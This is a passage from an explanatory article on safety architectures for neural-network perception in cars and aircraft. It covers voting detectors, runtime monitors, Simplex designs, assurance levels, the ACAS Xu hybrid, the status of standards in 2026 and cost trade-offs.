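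The catalogue has no entry for a vote whose result is itself checked, because the tool does not nest one arrangement inside another. In the car, three detectors could vote on the list, and the lidar layer could then test the planner's command against the switching distance. Suppose that on ordinary images each detector independently misses 1% of the pedestrians in the car's path. Using the vote instead of a single detector would reduce the share of pedestrians for whom the lidar layer has to brake from 1% to 0.03%. When all three detectors miss someone in winter clothes, the vote cannot correct the error and the lidar layer has to stop the car. Because this check comes after the vote, it also catches some of the voter's mistakes, such as discarding a pedestrian because two boxes did not quite match.

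The parts also have to stay separate on the computer. IEC 61508 requires engineers to develop all the software to the highest SIL present unless they can show that the parts are independent. SafeDSE applies this rule to each core. If a designer puts the detector on the same core as its SIL 3 monitor without a certified barrier between them, the detector also has to meet SIL 3, which the monitor was added to avoid.

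SafeDSE also generates a safety argument for each design, breaking the overall claim into smaller ones. Between 49% and 62% of the lowest-level claims are supported by a check that the software performed, for example that two channels run on separate hardware. Engineers still have to resolve the rest, including whether a checker or a vote is effective against the faults that matter, which the choice of cores cannot determine.

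### When one part is learned

Aircraft engineers assign each part a development assurance level (DAL), from E to A, which sets how rigorous its development process must be. Level A is for the most critical functions. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines how using a neural network as the main part affects the standard aviation arrangements. The table assumes that the function as a whole needs level A.

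| Arrangement | Levels with conventional software | Levels with a learned main part | What the learned version needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main part alone | Main A | Main A | A way to show that a network meets level A |
| Main part and monitor | Main C, monitor A | Main C, monitor A | A monitor that recognises unsafe outputs |
| Main part and backup | Main A, backup C | Main C, backup A | A network that notices its own failures |
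| Main part, monitor and backup | Main C, others A | Main C, others A | A suitable monitor and a backup that can take over |

The monitor in the second arrangement can only disconnect the network or mark its output as invalid, which is enough if losing the function does little harm. The backup arrangement keeps the function running, but the main part has to detect its own failure and hand over. Conventional software can often do this, since a missing output is easier to detect than a wrong one. But if a pedestrian detector wrongly reports an empty road with high confidence, nothing triggers the handover. Fenn and colleagues found little evidence that learned perception can detect its own failures.

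Combining all three parts removes that weakness, because a separate monitor decides when the conventional backup takes over. This is the Simplex arrangement, and it is the one that most clearly lets the learned part carry less of the burden. Fenn and colleagues list three conditions for developing the network to level C when the parts around it are at level A:

1. The designer may take credit for the arrangement only once. If two dissimilar systems on the aircraft have already justified a lower level, a monitor inside one of them cannot justify a further reduction.
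2. The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the network in all operating conditions.
3. No failure of the network may cause the monitor to fail.

They think isolating the parts from each other could in principle meet the third condition, but they doubt that anyone can meet the first two with a neural network. The three runway monitors described earlier missed about half of the detector's errors, far too many to meet the second condition. Level C is also demanding, and the field had no agreed way to show that a network had reached it.

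In 2020, EASA, the European aviation regulator, and Daedalean, which develops learned systems for aircraft, published an extract from a joint report. According to Fenn and colleagues, the two organizations claimed that failure rates could be determined for a learned component in a safety-critical aviation application. They withheld the explanation of the method from the public extract, so outside engineers could not check the claim.

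Most networks receive images that ordinary software has already cropped, resized or normalised. If the monitor receives the same processed image and the software has cropped out the edge of the road, the network and the monitor will both miss a pedestrian standing there. To prevent this, the designer has to develop the shared software to level A or give the monitor the raw image.

A monitor with its own sensor avoids this problem. It could measure light and fog, for example, and raise an alarm when a network trained in good visibility meets conditions it can't handle. Jha, Rushby and Shankar objected in 2020 that the main system will surely have better perception than its monitor, and concluded that the monitor should use the main system's sensors. Their argument is reasonable for judging a complicated scene, but sharing sensors loses the protection against a dirty lens or low sun. A separate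 sensor looks like the better choice for a simple question, such as whether a solid object lies ahead.

The designer must also consider how often the backup will run. The runway monitors rejected 40.8% of the images, so a backup that took over after every alarm would control the aircraft for much of the landing. Engineers would then have to judge the aircraft's safety largely by the backup's performance.

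### Networks with a table for the difficult cases

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. From a few quantities, such as the other aircraft's distance and direction, it advises how to avoid a collision. A conventional version looks up the advice in a large table. In 2021, Damour, de Grancey and colleagues proposed a hybrid in which several neural networks replace much of the table. As Fenn and colleagues describe it, the design works roughly as follows:

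1. During development, engineers find the regions of the input space where the networks perform poorly.
2. They use formal verification (mathematical proof) to show that the networks are consistent with the table in the other regions.
3. In flight, a check determines which region the current input lies in.
4. The networks give the advice in the regions covered by the proof, and the table gives it in the rest.

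The table does not catch the networks' mistakes, although its designers call it a "safety net". For any input, only one of the two gives advice, and nothing compares it with what the other would advise. If the networks stop working, the aircraft loses collision avoidance in the regions they cover. Fenn and colleagues therefore class the hybrid as effectively a single channel. The networks, the table and the check that chooses between them all need the full assurance level, so adding the table does not lower the level the networks must meet.

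A table-based system could do the whole job without networks, but the hybrid's networks need much less memory and power than the full table. The hybrid's designers reported these savings and produced the proof of consistency. Fenn and colleagues independently analysed the hybrid's structure but did not test it.

The proof is possible because the table defines the advice for every input. A pedestrian detector has no such table, so its designer could not prove which images the network would get right or build a simple check that sends the difficult ones elsewhere. Aircraft have used monitors successfully where the danger is easy to calculate, as in the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system.

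### Checks on learned perception in road vehicles

The car in the Tempe crash could have worked as a doer/checker pair if Volvo's own emergency braking had stayed on to check Uber's experimental system. A simulation by Volvo, the car's maker, and an independent closed-course test by Thatcham both suggest that the braking would have helped, but neither tested it as a checker on a car that Uber's software was driving.

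Two research proposals from 2022 correct a learned output before the planner uses it. Groß, Adler and colleagues consider a network that estimates a quantity, such as the friction between tyres and road, and the uncertainty of that estimate. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, ordinary software replaces the estimate with a worst-case value. With a confident estimate of a dry road, the car could brake at 6 m/s² and use a switching distance of 23.25 m. With an uncertain estimate, it would assume 3 m/s² and switch at 42 m.

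This correction fails when the network is confidently wrong, because the car then keeps the short switching distance on a wet road. In another version, the software tolerates more uncertainty when the situation carries little risk. Fenn and colleagues consider this circular, because the system needs reliable perception to decide that the risk is low. They also doubt that aviation regulators would accept this version for critical functions, because it reduces a safety margin to improve performance, and fail-safe design requires margins for unforeseen conditions.

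Schuster, Seferis and colleagues instead enlarge the detector's boxes so that each one is certain to contain the whole object. Simple geometry shows how much this takes. Suppose that every detected box has an intersection over union (IoU) of at least *τ* with the true one. In the worst case, the detected box has width *w*, and the true box has the same height but extends further to one side, to a total width of *w*/*τ*. Its far edge is then *w*/*τ* − *w*/2 from the centre of the detected box. To reach that edge while staying centred, the detected box has to grow by a factor of

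(*w*/*τ* − *w*/2) / (*w*/2) = 2/*τ* − 1

For *τ* = 0.8, the factor is 1.5, so a box that shows a pedestrian as 0.6 m wide grows to 0.9 m, a modest increase in exchange for certainty. For *τ* = 0.5, the factor is 3 and the box grows to 1.8 m, so the car might fail to pass the pedestrian even though there is room.

The guarantee holds only for IoU values as high as those measured during development, and it doesn't cover a pedestrian the detector misses, because there is no box to enlarge. Fenn and colleagues suggest combining the method with either a monitor for unfamiliar inputs or a second channel that has a different sensor and detector, plus a vote or sensor fusion to settle disagreements. For the padded coat, the second channel is the better choice, because the image is not unusual enough to trigger most monitors for unfamiliar inputs.

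### Rules and standards in late 2026

Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues explain in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* that older functional-safety standards did not recommend AI techniques for safety-critical systems. Newer documents address learned components directly, but several are still drafts.

In November 2025, the European aviation regulator EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's technical guidance, issued in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or act under their oversight. A new issue, proposed on 3 June 2026 and opened for ten weeks of comments, would extend the guidance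 to systems that may act with little or no human intervention.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists "AI safety risk mitigation" as a building block of EASA's framework, separate from the assurance of the learned component. The EASA conference paper suggests asking applicants how they will detect degraded performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment, but it does not prescribe a monitor or a number of versions. It also proposes that software tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. This resembles the case for a verified checker, but it applies to tools that aviation organisations use in their work, not to a network that flies the aircraft.

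The main industry standard for learned components in aircraft is not yet finished. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing it jointly, as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August 2025. That month, the two bodies' *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft and now gives 31 December 2026 as the target, with supporting information and use cases to follow in mid-2027. Fenn and colleagues, two of whom sat on the committee, wrote in 2023 that the draft's guidance on architecture was largely implicit. A designer who hopes to develop a monitored network to level C may therefore have to agree the details with the regulator.

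Outside aviation, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) comes closest to the subject of monitors. It covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. As a technical report, it informs designers but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification in several parts. The proposed scope of Part 2 includes guidance on architectures in which conventional technology keeps a system with AI safe. Part 3 gives examples, and voting on a committee draft of it closed on 11 April 2026.

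Two specialised documents apply to road vehicles. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles, in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which is provisional and less than a full standard. UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its third edition appeared in March 2023 and added autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A manufacturer that relies on a monitor or a vote would have to explain there why it works and what could make it fail.

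### What the two designs cost

Three detectors of the same size need three times the computing power of one. Making each network smaller removes only part of the increase. Wang and Feizi's 16 narrow networks still took about 5.6 times as long as one wide network to classify the same images.

The amount of computation a monitor needs depends on its type. A rule that compares two distances needs almost none. The small network in Yatbaz and colleagues' lidar monitor itself adds only about 0.16 milliseconds per check. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor runs a second large image network beside the detector, so it may need as much computing power as another version of the detector. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki assume in their model that a checker takes 30% of its doer's time, but this figure is not a measurement.

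A vote and a monitor delay the planner in different ways. Suppose three detectors return results after 60, 70 and 95 milliseconds. If the first two agree, a two-of-three voter can pass on their result after 70 milliseconds. Otherwise it has to wait for the third, and the car travels another 38 cm. With only the first detector and a monitor that takes 5 milliseconds to check its result, the check would finish after 65 milliseconds. In SafeDSE's model, the checker's result can take up to one cycle to reach the doer. At ten images a second, the car could travel 1.5 m in that time.

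Development costs are harder to compare because the published estimates disagree. SafeDSE multiplies the cost of developing software without safety requirements by a factor for each SIL. For SIL 3, Myklebust and colleagues estimate a factor of 5.18, while Klosterman estimates 1.70. Both estimate 1.13 for SIL 1. The table applies both sets of estimates to a function that needs SIL 3, assuming that the main component costs 100 units without safety requirements and each checker costs 20. With two checkers at SIL 3, the catalogue would allow the main component to be two levels lower, at SIL 1.

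| Arrangement | Cost with Myklebust's estimates | Cost with Klosterman's |
|---|---|---|
| One component at SIL 3 | 518 | 170 |
| One component at SIL 1 with two checkers at SIL 3 | 320 | 181 |
| Three versions at SIL 3, without the voter | 1,554 | 510 |

Three versions cost by far the most on either estimate. The checkers cost 38% less than a single component on the first estimate and 6% more on the second, so a designer can't assume that a monitor will save money. The multipliers also describe conventional software. No such figure exists for raising a pedestrian detector to SIL 3, because there is no accepted way to do it. The stronger reason to add a verified monitor to a learned component is that the function may not be approved without one.

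The designs also need different data. Multiple versions of a detector help most when their training data differ, so three detectors may need three separate collections of labelled images. A rule monitor needs no training data, but testing it requires real detector errors. A monitor trained on such errors needs many more of them, and may need new ones each time the detector is updated.
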